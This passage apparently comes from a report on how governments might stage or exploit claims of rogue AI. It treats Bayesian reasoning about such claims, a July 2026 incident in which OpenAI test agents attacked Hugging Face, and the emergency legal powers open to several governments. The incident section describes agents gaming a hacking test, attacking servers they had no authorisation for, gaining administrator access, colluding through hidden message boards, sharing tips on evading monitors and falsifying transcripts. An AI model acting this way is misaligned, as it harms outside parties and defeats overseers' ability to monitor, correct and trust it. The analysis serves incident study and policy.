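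Later researchers found that newspapers had largely exaggerated the mass panic. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow set out the case in a 2013 article for Slate. A ratings company had telephoned about 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% of those who answered were listening to the play. Cantril relied on a survey taken six weeks later, after people had read about the panic, and he counted those who said they had been excited or disturbed as having panicked. Newspapers also had a motive to exaggerate, because radio was taking their advertising.

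The broadcast frightened some listeners, which shows that a convincing format can fool people, but not that a whole country will panic over one announcement. The false story that lasted was the one about the public's gullibility, which millions of people accepted because it was vivid and came from sources they trusted.

Government officials who believe the public will panic could use that as an excuse to keep the evidence for a rogue AI claim secret and act before anyone can check it.

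### Why belief can be reasonable

A person can believe a false announcement without being gullible. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. It combines an estimate of how likely the claim was before the evidence arrived, called a *prior*, with estimates of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has really escaped on 2% of the occasions when officials might announce an escape, and that officials announce one with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.05 if it isn't. Over 1,000 such occasions, they would announce 18 of the 20 real escapes, and would also announce an escape on 49 of the 980 occasions when there was none. Of the 67 announcements, 18 would be true, so someone who hears one should think it about 27% likely to be true.

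If the prior rises to 10%, there are 100 real escapes and 90 true announcements, against 45 false ones, so an announcement is true about 67% of the time. The officials are as honest as before and have offered no more proof, but it is now reasonable to think they are probably right.

True incidents and expert warnings can both make people more likely to believe a new claim of rogue AI. Before July 2026, someone might have doubted that a model could get out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described cases in which their own models did so. *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, expects more autonomous cyberattacks if development continues on its present course. It is reasonable to take this evidence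 into account, even if someone who fakes an incident later benefits from it.

The incidents of 2026 should raise belief in some claims of rogue AI more than in others. They are good evidence that a model can get into systems it isn't authorized to access, but weaker evidence that a model could keep running while its operators tried to stop it, or that it would attack hospitals.

The other numbers matter as much as the prior. The table shows how strongly a reasonable person should believe the announcement as officials become more willing to announce an escape that hasn't happened. All the values are invented, and the chance that officials announce a real escape stays at 0.9.

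| Prior | False announcement: 0.05 | False announcement: 0.3 | False announcement: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 67% | 25% | 10% |

In the last column, officials are equally likely to announce an escape whether or not one has happened, so the announcement provides no evidence and belief does not change.

The two changes may well happen together. A run of real incidents makes a new one more plausible, and so makes faking one more tempting to anybody who wants an excuse. If the prior rises from 2% to 10% while the chance of a false announcement rises from 5% to 30%, belief in an announced incident should end up at 25%, slightly lower than before the real incidents. Listeners who adjusted for only the first change would be far too confident that the announced incident was real.

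### Distrust and party loyalty

Distrust can also make people reject a true claim. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that talk of danger can help an AI company raise money. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien that when OpenAI warns about its models, investors hear a boast about their abilities. People who reason this way may treat even a confession as advertising, as many did in July 2026.

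Low trust in AI companies wouldn't reliably help or hurt someone faking an incident. A distrustful person might believe the government because the company has lied before, or might assume that the two staged the incident together.

Political loyalty may determine whether many people believe a claim of rogue AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed.

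The change of president seems a likelier cause of the swap than anything AI did, since both groups were watching the same technology. Trump took office in January 2025 and resisted slowing AI down, which probably made the industry more attractive to his supporters and less attractive to his opponents.

Democrats and Republicans also differ on how dangerous AI is. In a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called its risks very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). They agree more about how fast it is advancing. In YouGov's poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

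If a Republican president announced that an AI had escaped, his supporters would tend to trust him but worry less about AI than Democrats, who would tend to distrust him. The polls don't show whether trust in the president or worry about AI would matter more. Both sides might believe the claim, for different reasons, or both might reject it. Many people would probably wait to hear what politicians on their own side said, so someone who faked an incident with allies in only one party could leave the country split over whether anything had happened.

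## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the claim that it was staged

When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commentators disagreed about what had happened. Some called it a marketing stunt, some thought OpenAI's staff had made a careless mistake and blamed the software, and others thought the company had really lost control of its models. The evidence that came out over the next two months was unusually good, partly because OpenAI was not the only organisation with records.

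### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company said that it had found an intruder in part of its systems earlier that week and had told law enforcement. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that Hugging Face suspected a frontier developer because the attack was so sophisticated.

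OpenAI had not yet noticed the activity when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Its own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In the announcement, it credited its security team with discovering the activity internally but did not mention that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure (OpenAI, 2026).

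Much of the story took longer to come out.

| When it happened | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in training at OpenAI exchanged messages without permission and got onto the internet | August, from OpenAI |
| Earlier in 2026, for about two months | OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | September, from Reuters and outside researchers |
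| From 5 July | OpenAI's security staff cleaned up a system that the agents had misused | August, from OpenAI |
| From 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| 13 to 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own network | August, from OpenAI |

OpenAI published much of this voluntarily. Platformer pointed out that nothing required it to release so much detail.

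### What outsiders' records could show

Hugging Face had its own log of the attack, with more than 17,000 events. It used AI to reconstruct the timeline from that log and published its first conclusions before OpenAI had given any account. The claim that an AI had run the whole attack therefore came from the victim, which had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to invent or exaggerate the attack afterwards would have had to match the times and actions already in Hugging Face's log.

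In late July Hugging Face published a 23-page follow-up report. OpenAI contributed to it, according to Fortune (2026), so it is less independent than the 16 July disclosure. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a third company, JFrog, confirmed security flaws that OpenAI's models had found in its software.

Hugging Face had interests in how the intrusion was described. A break-in is less embarrassing when the attacker is formidable, and the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the incident to argue for developing AI in the open. But those interests give the company little reason to invent an intrusion and report it to the police.

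A more important limit of Hugging Face's log was that it could not show the intruder's instructions. The company's evidence on 16 July was equally consistent with a criminal using an AI to attack it and with an AI acting against its developer's wishes.

Outsiders' records also exposed the wiki episode. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the site to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

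About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. That is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", including someone who wants to frame the company. A better clue is that the edits stopped abruptly after the site received visits the researchers traced to OpenAI. The company confirmed the episode after Reuters reported it.

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

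### The METR and Redwood inquiry

Only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and their written reasoning. In late July it let in three outside researchers. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

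*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of an unsanctioned message board where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they took a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them used the message board, mostly to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold.

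These findings corrected OpenAI's first explanation that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Many agents could already produce the answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they expected a check that would catch them, although OpenAI's version of the test had none.

Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated. All the examples the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no case of an agent successfully altering a stored transcript afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to part of its network. Investigators of an AI incident therefore have to check whether the AI changed the records, as well as whether people did.

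To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) asks why OpenAI had not preserved the rest. Wijk and colleagues thought technical resets explained at least part of the gap.

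The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers never noticed Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have.

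### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI set the scope of the researchers' work, giving them seven questions about the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the misbehaviour in training since May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, the quality of the company's safeguards and its response to the incident. The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off access to it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning.

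Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with a company if they want to get access again.

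Wijk and colleagues partly conceded Krueger's point but stood by their conclusions. They wrote that they had known their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

They also defended the access they had. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. It also shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. The original plan was for two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they described the gaps this left, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set, covering agents that had used the message board whether or not those agents had attacked anyone. They said OpenAI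 had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it, and they called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

Wildeford's criticism and METR's defence are compatible. The researchers' access was good enough to establish in outline what the agents did during one week in July, but much too narrow to establish how the behaviour had developed or whether managers had ignored it. OpenAI had most to lose on those last two questions. People with no access to OpenAI brought the wiki episode to light within two weeks of the report. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had denied the researchers any information they requested, and whether it had given them data about the wiki.

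### The stunt theory

In July, people used the word "marketing" to accuse OpenAI either of arranging the break-in for publicity or of using a real one for publicity.

A few people made, or at least raised, the more serious accusation. One Bluesky user told Platformer that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Martin Alderson asked in the title of a post whether this was the first known runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt" (Willison, 2026, *The first known runaway AI agent*).

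The best evidence that the incident was staged was circumstantial. OpenAI had chosen a test that asked models to hack, and had deliberately turned down their safeguards. It was competing with Anthropic, whose Mythos model had a reputation for hacking, and an initial public offering was approaching. In its announcement, OpenAI described the incident as a partnership with Hugging Face, emphasized how capable the models were, and offered Hugging Face special access to them.

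This evidence supports the charge that OpenAI exploited a real event much better than the claim that it staged one. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" but complained that it underplayed what OpenAI had done (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Klonick, a law professor, thought the apology also served as an advertisement, but said she was not accusing OpenAI of orchestrating the breach.

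The order of disclosure counts heavily against a stunt, because Hugging Face had reported a crime before OpenAI said anything. A stunt would also have required OpenAI to plan publicity that depended on its own confession. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (Weiß 2026) quotes Robert Miles, who mocked the idea that "Our product sometimes goes out of control and commits multiple felonies" could be a sales pitch. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, points out that OpenAI could in principle have stayed silent, since Hugging Face had not named it. He gives the company some credit for coming forward, though less than if nobody had known about the attack.

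OpenAI also said the main model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This weakens the argument for a commercial motive but doesn't rule one out, because a frightening prototype could still impress investors, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

The wiki is stronger evidence against staging. If OpenAI had wanted to impress the public with its rogue agents, it could have pointed to the thousands of messages they had already posted publicly on a German website, but it didn't mention them.

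The break-in would count as provoked only if somebody had steered the agents towards it. Wijk and colleagues describe instructions that steered them away from it, directing each agent to use one specified weakness in a target program and warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model, so the outsiders could not fully check whether someone had shaped it to misbehave, but as far as they understood, nobody had built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

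There is no good evidence that anyone staged the intrusion, and a good deal of evidence that nobody did.

### Human failure and loss of control

More serious critics accepted that the break-in was real and blamed the people at OpenAI. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" and wrote that no agent had gone rogue, since the systems in such a test are designed to get around restrictions and hack into servers. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of a model going rogue let the companies avoid admitting that they had botched an experiment. If these critics are right, OpenAI exaggerated how far its models acted on their own.

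The August reports strengthened the case for human failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the security problem of 5 July did not realize that agents were communicating with each other. They had the affected system rebuilt, and the tests resumed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents broke out again two days after the clean-up and that staff did not notice.

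The test also encouraged cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded one of the models behind the incident for increasingly elaborate cheating.

The evidence gave less support to Newport's claim that nothing had gone rogue. The agents had permission to hack a particular target in a particular way, and that permission did not cover another company's servers. Some of them recognised this. OpenAI published the reasoning of one agent, which called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against its goal.

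Klonick was only partly right when she wrote in July that the models had escaped because "someone left the door open". OpenAI had given the agents a route to outside software and had failed to act on earlier escapes, but the agents also found and used previously unknown flaws.

The later reports also showed that the incident was bigger than OpenAI had announced. In its July statement, OpenAI referred to a combination of models but did not mention hundreds of cooperating agents, earlier escapes during training or administrator access to OpenAI's own network. Critics had accused OpenAI of hyping the incident, but its announcement left out much of the most alarming material, some of which OpenAI may not have known yet.

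Those who saw the incident as a true loss of control included Platformer's columnist and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI. OpenAI came to a similar view in August, calling the incident a "warning shot" and describing "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company had an interest in that wording, because it draws attention away from its staff, but the transcripts support it. They show agents dividing up the work, taking on goals from one another and in some cases stopping work on their own tasks.

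The incident fits only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents clearly acted against their operators' intentions, but nobody at OpenAI stopped them for about a week because nobody had noticed what they were doing. Once OpenAI's staff understood, they began shutting down the test runs, and no published evidence shows that the agents could have prevented this. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face had already stopped on 12 July. The outside researchers could not determine why, but Kahn reports that they thought OpenAI had probably ended those runs without realising what the agents were doing.

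It is therefore fair to call the intrusion both a human failure and a loss of control, as Platformer had argued in July. OpenAI's staff created the conditions for it and missed the warnings, and the agents then did things that nobody had asked for.

The public got the evidence for that conclusion only five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Two members of Congress had already unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act on 22 July, one day after the announcement.

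## Legal powers that a claimed AI emergency could open

The AI Kill Switch Act has not become law, so American officials who announced an AI emergency would have to rely on older statutes, which Congress wrote for wars, shortages, foreign threats and untrustworthy suppliers. None of these statutes has conditions for use designed for an AI system that has escaped its operators, but several have conditions broad enough that a determined government could try to invoke them.

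| Law | Finding, and who makes it | What officials may order | How long it lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA), Title I | The president or a delegate thinks the order necessary or appropriate for national defense | Companies must put government orders first and accept them; the government may allocate materials, services and facilities | No fixed limit on an order, but the power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it | Federal courts, after the order |
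| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Blocking or regulating property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest | One year, renewable | Federal courts; Congress can end the emergency, subject to a veto |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president proclaims a war or threat of war; for radio, another national emergency is enough | Closing or taking over communications facilities, with compensation | For wired facilities, up to six months after the war or threat ends | Federal courts, including on compensation |
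| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department finds that an export may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain other uses | A licence requirement, which the department can impose by private letter | Until the department lifts it | Very limited, because the Act rules out the usual court review of agency decisions |
| Pentagon supply-chain statute | The defense secretary or a service secretary finds exclusion necessary and milder measures unavailable | Keeping a supplier out of contracts for sensitive military systems | No fixed limit | Federal courts, but officials who keep their reasons secret can block bid protests |
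| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The head of defense, homeland security or intelligence acts on an interagency council's advice | Excluding or removing a supplier's products from federal systems | Until officials rescind the order | A federal appeals court in Washington |

### What officials would have to find

The DPA, which dates from the Korean War, is the easiest of these laws to invoke. Under its main power, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president needs only to deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the military can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these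 additional findings as a condition for any use of Title I. But the statute requires them only for controls on general civilian distribution, so an order aimed at one AI company could probably avoid them.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, points out that "national defense" in the Act includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a claimed AI attack on hospitals would fit easily. She nevertheless argues that the Act should be read narrowly, as a way to secure tangible supplies in a real crisis, and that presidents overreached when they used it to keep meat plants open and speed up deliveries to baby-formula makers. She also objects to using it against AI dangers that have not yet materialised, so on her reading the government would have a much better case after an announced attack than after a forecast of one.

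IEEPA is harder to use because the threat must come at least substantially from abroad. A model that escaped from a California company on its own would not obviously qualify, but one that foreign spies had stolen or manipulated would. The section 706 power over wired networks requires a war or the threat of one. Anyone looking for a pretext would therefore have a reason to falsely blame a foreign state, since that would open legal powers that a malfunction would not.

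Judges usually accept a president's word that an emergency exists, but they are more willing to decide what a statute allows. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had based on IEEPA. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) connects that ruling to the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from vague wording. He thinks the doctrine would also count against ambitious uses of the DPA. An AI developer could cite the ruling, but a court victory might come late, as importers had paid the tariffs for about a year before they won.

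The DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in the autumn of 2025.

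If the Defense Production Act lapsed again, the government would still have some ways to prioritize its orders. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not sign new priority contracts but could arguably place new priority orders under some existing ones. When the Act lapsed in 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that based priority orders on other statutes.

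The DPA protects people from damages for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists this protection among the Act's permanent provisions. A cloud company could therefore cut off a developer on the government's instructions with little fear of a lawsuit, even if the emergency turned out to be fake, which makes obeying safer for the company than asking for proof.

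### Stopping a model

Export controls are the quickest way to restrict a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes "is-informed" letters, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence for something it wants to export. The department has often used them to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. The government doesn't publish these letters, so outsiders may be unable to see what officials found, let alone test it.

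The letters can be used against a model because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. But the finding that Just Security describes concerns weapons of mass destruction, so officials worried about a rogue AI would have to base their case on what foreigners might do with the model.

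A president could also use IEEPA to cut off foreign users, but the law exempts "information or informational materials." In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers, and perhaps a model's weights, are also information. The courts have not settled either point.

The DPA is mainly a law for getting things made, but the Commerce Department's rules for allocating scarce goods let it issue *directives* ordering a company to stop making a product. Nobody has tested a directive against an AI model. A judge might well decide that the government was using a supply law to regulate safety, which Congress had not asked it to do.

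A president who used Section 706 to close a network facility and isolate one model would also disconnect everyone else who relied on that facility, possibly including the hospitals the order was supposed to protect.

No statute clearly lets the federal government order an American company to stop running a model for American users on the grounds that the model is out of control. This gap might matter little in a real emergency, since most developers would presumably want to stop the model too. It matters more when a developer believes the government is wrong about the facts, because the developer then has a serious argument for refusing.

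### Directing a model's use

Officials who want to keep a model running on their own terms would probably turn to the Defense Production Act (DPA). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, during their dispute over military uses of Claude. Rozenshtein argues that the legality of such an order depends on exactly what the government demands.

The least controversial demand is for priority, which means a company must serve the government before other customers but can give it the same product. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The Act also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and lets him allocate services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has used it little since, so courts have had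 few chances to set limits.

These broader powers depend largely on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, notes that some federal agencies believe they can require companies to supply things they don't ordinarily make. He disagrees because he thinks Congress would have needed to grant such a power clearly. Commerce Department rules partly support him, because by default a company may refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply.

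Rozenshtein applies this distinction to two possible demands. In the first, the government demands Claude without the disputed contract terms. Its lawyers could argue that this would change only the terms of sale, not the weights or capabilities. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein finds the question close, but thinks the allocation power's broad wording arguably favours the government.

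In the second, the government orders Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refuses. That looks much more like demanding a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, but a court might not accept that retraining qualifies. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. But the FBI relied on a much weaker statute than the DPA, so the comparison is of limited help to Anthropic.

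An order to retrain a model might also violate the First Amendment. If a developer's training choices are expression, the order would compel the company to express values it rejects. Legal scholars disagree about whether training counts as expression, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

A claim of rogue AI would be hard to reconcile with either demand, since officials who fear a model have little reason to want it running with fewer restrictions. Rozenshtein noticed a similar contradiction in Secretary Hegseth calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to compel access to its technology.

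Disobeying a Defense Production Act order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take only days. The government may not need to issue an order, because even an uncertain legal threat can make a company give in. The supply-chain statutes let officials stop buying from a developer, which can cost it a great deal of money, but they don't give officials any control over its models.

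### Taking possession, and the steel seizure case

Congress once gave the president a general power to requisition property for national defense. It was in Title II of the original DPA, and Congress let it expire in 1953. Two narrower statutes still allow the government to take over factories:

- The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* applies in wartime or when war is imminent. The president may order products from a company and take immediate possession of certain plants if it doesn't comply.
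- The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* does not require a war. The president must decide that national security calls for prompt delivery of goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. The government may take possession if the company refuses or fails to deliver.

Both powers apply only if a company fails to fill an order, so an AI incident alone would not trigger either. Officials could still cite an incident to justify an order they expected the company to refuse. They would then have to persuade a court that a data centre is a plant and that a trained model is the kind of article Congress meant, which seems a strained reading of the law.

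Other laws offer partial substitutes. An allocation order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) might reserve a data centre's capacity for the government, which would provide the compute but not the weights. Federal agents can seize servers as evidence of a crime if a judge finds probable cause and issues a warrant, but the owner can ask for the servers back, and the warrant would not authorise agents to use the model.

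A president who took a developer's weights and data centres anyway would have to rely on the Constitution, so the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is relevant. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of steel, so he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

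The companies sued, and in June the Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Congress had passed laws that allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met those conditions. One of these laws was the DPA, and the government called its old requisition procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Five years earlier, Congress had also declined to let presidents settle strikes by seizing factories.

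Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) has become the standard test of presidential power. That power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Jackson also wrote that the Constitution's framers knew how emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation."

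An AI company could argue that the president's legal authority for a seizure would be at its weakest, because Congress deliberately gave up the requisition power and set conditions on what remained. The government would reply that Congress has never considered the seizure of a rogue model. It might also cite Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman but thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had not set a procedure.

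I think the company has the better argument, particularly if the model has already stopped running. The government's case would be strongest during an attack that was still spreading, when a court would have little time to check whether the attack was real. Although *Youngstown* ended a seizure in about eight weeks, a similar victory would help an AI company less, because officials could keep a copy of the weights.

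### Nationalisation with and without ownership

*Formal nationalisation* means the government becomes the owner. If it takes a company without the owners' consent, it needs legal authority and must pay just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. None of the laws in the table lets the president simply transfer an American AI company's shares to the government. IEEPA allows confiscation only of foreigners' property, and only after an attack or during armed hostilities.

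The Cairo Review calls a gradual loss of private control much more likely. In the first stage it describes, the government learns what companies are doing through reports and tests. In the second, companies need permission for some training runs and releases. In the third, AI work moves into classified facilities, and the government decides how companies use some of their capacity. Private investors could own the companies throughout. An executive order in June 2026 moved slightly in this direction by inviting developers to give the government 30 days of early access to new models.

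Contracts can have much the same effect. A company that depends on government work may accept terms that no statute could impose, and it can't easily go to court over a deal it signed.

Equity stakes fall between contracts and full ownership. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, examines three deals from 2025:

- The government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, using money Congress had provided to encourage chip manufacturing.
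- The Defense Department agreed to take stock and warrants worth 15% of the mining company MP Materials, apparently under another part of the DPA.
- As a condition of letting a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel, the government received a *golden share*, which gives it a say in certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad or cutting planned investments.

Few statutes expressly allow such stakes. The government relies on broad wording that doesn't forbid them, and Harrell thinks this may well be enough for minority holdings. A controlling stake would be riskier because a 1945 law requires specific authority from Congress before an agency acquires a corporation to act on its behalf. The government could argue that an AI company would not be acting on an agency's behalf.

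The companies' consent may be the government's best protection against lawsuits. Truman took the steel mills against their owners' wishes, and the owners sued. A company that has agreed to hand over shares is unlikely to sue, even if it agreed under pressure. Competitors or shareholders might, but Harrell expects them to face procedural obstacles.

Officials could use an AI scare as leverage over a company, offering to lift a shutdown order in return for a golden share that gave them a veto over future releases. They would not need emergency powers to obtain the share, and the company might sign before anyone had established whether the incident was real. In past bailouts, the government usually sold its shares once the crisis had passed, but its golden share in U.S. Steel is reportedly perpetual.

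### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China has included AI in its general system for handling disasters. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency law sets out four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the same phases to generative AI and sort incidents into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped.

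A Chinese official would have less need to stage an incident than an American official would. China's emergency law already lets authorities requisition property, and the government also influences AI companies through licensing, procurement and access to compute. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and predicts that Beijing would tighten it in a crisis before seizing anything. A formal takeover might drive away the researchers who make a company worth controlling.

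The European Union has focused on getting information quickly. Under its voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models report serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. These reports would put the company's account on record early, though they would not settle whether an official's claim was true.

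The United Kingdom has a clearer power to take property than the United States. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The Act lists disruption to health services and electronic communications, so the invented hospital attack would qualify. The regulations can let the government requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation.

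Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing laws may not be enough, and the regulations must be proportionate. The regulations lapse if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them, and otherwise after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Courts can also strike them down. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A British government that invented an AI emergency would have to defend its claim in Parliament within about a week, but one with a large majority would probably win the vote.

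## Two United States actions against Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then argued that the company might sabotage the Claude models it supplied to the military. In June the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic disputed both claims. Neither case involved a staged incident or an official claim that a model had escaped, but both show how officials make claims of AI danger and how long it can take others to test them.

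### How a contract dispute became a security risk

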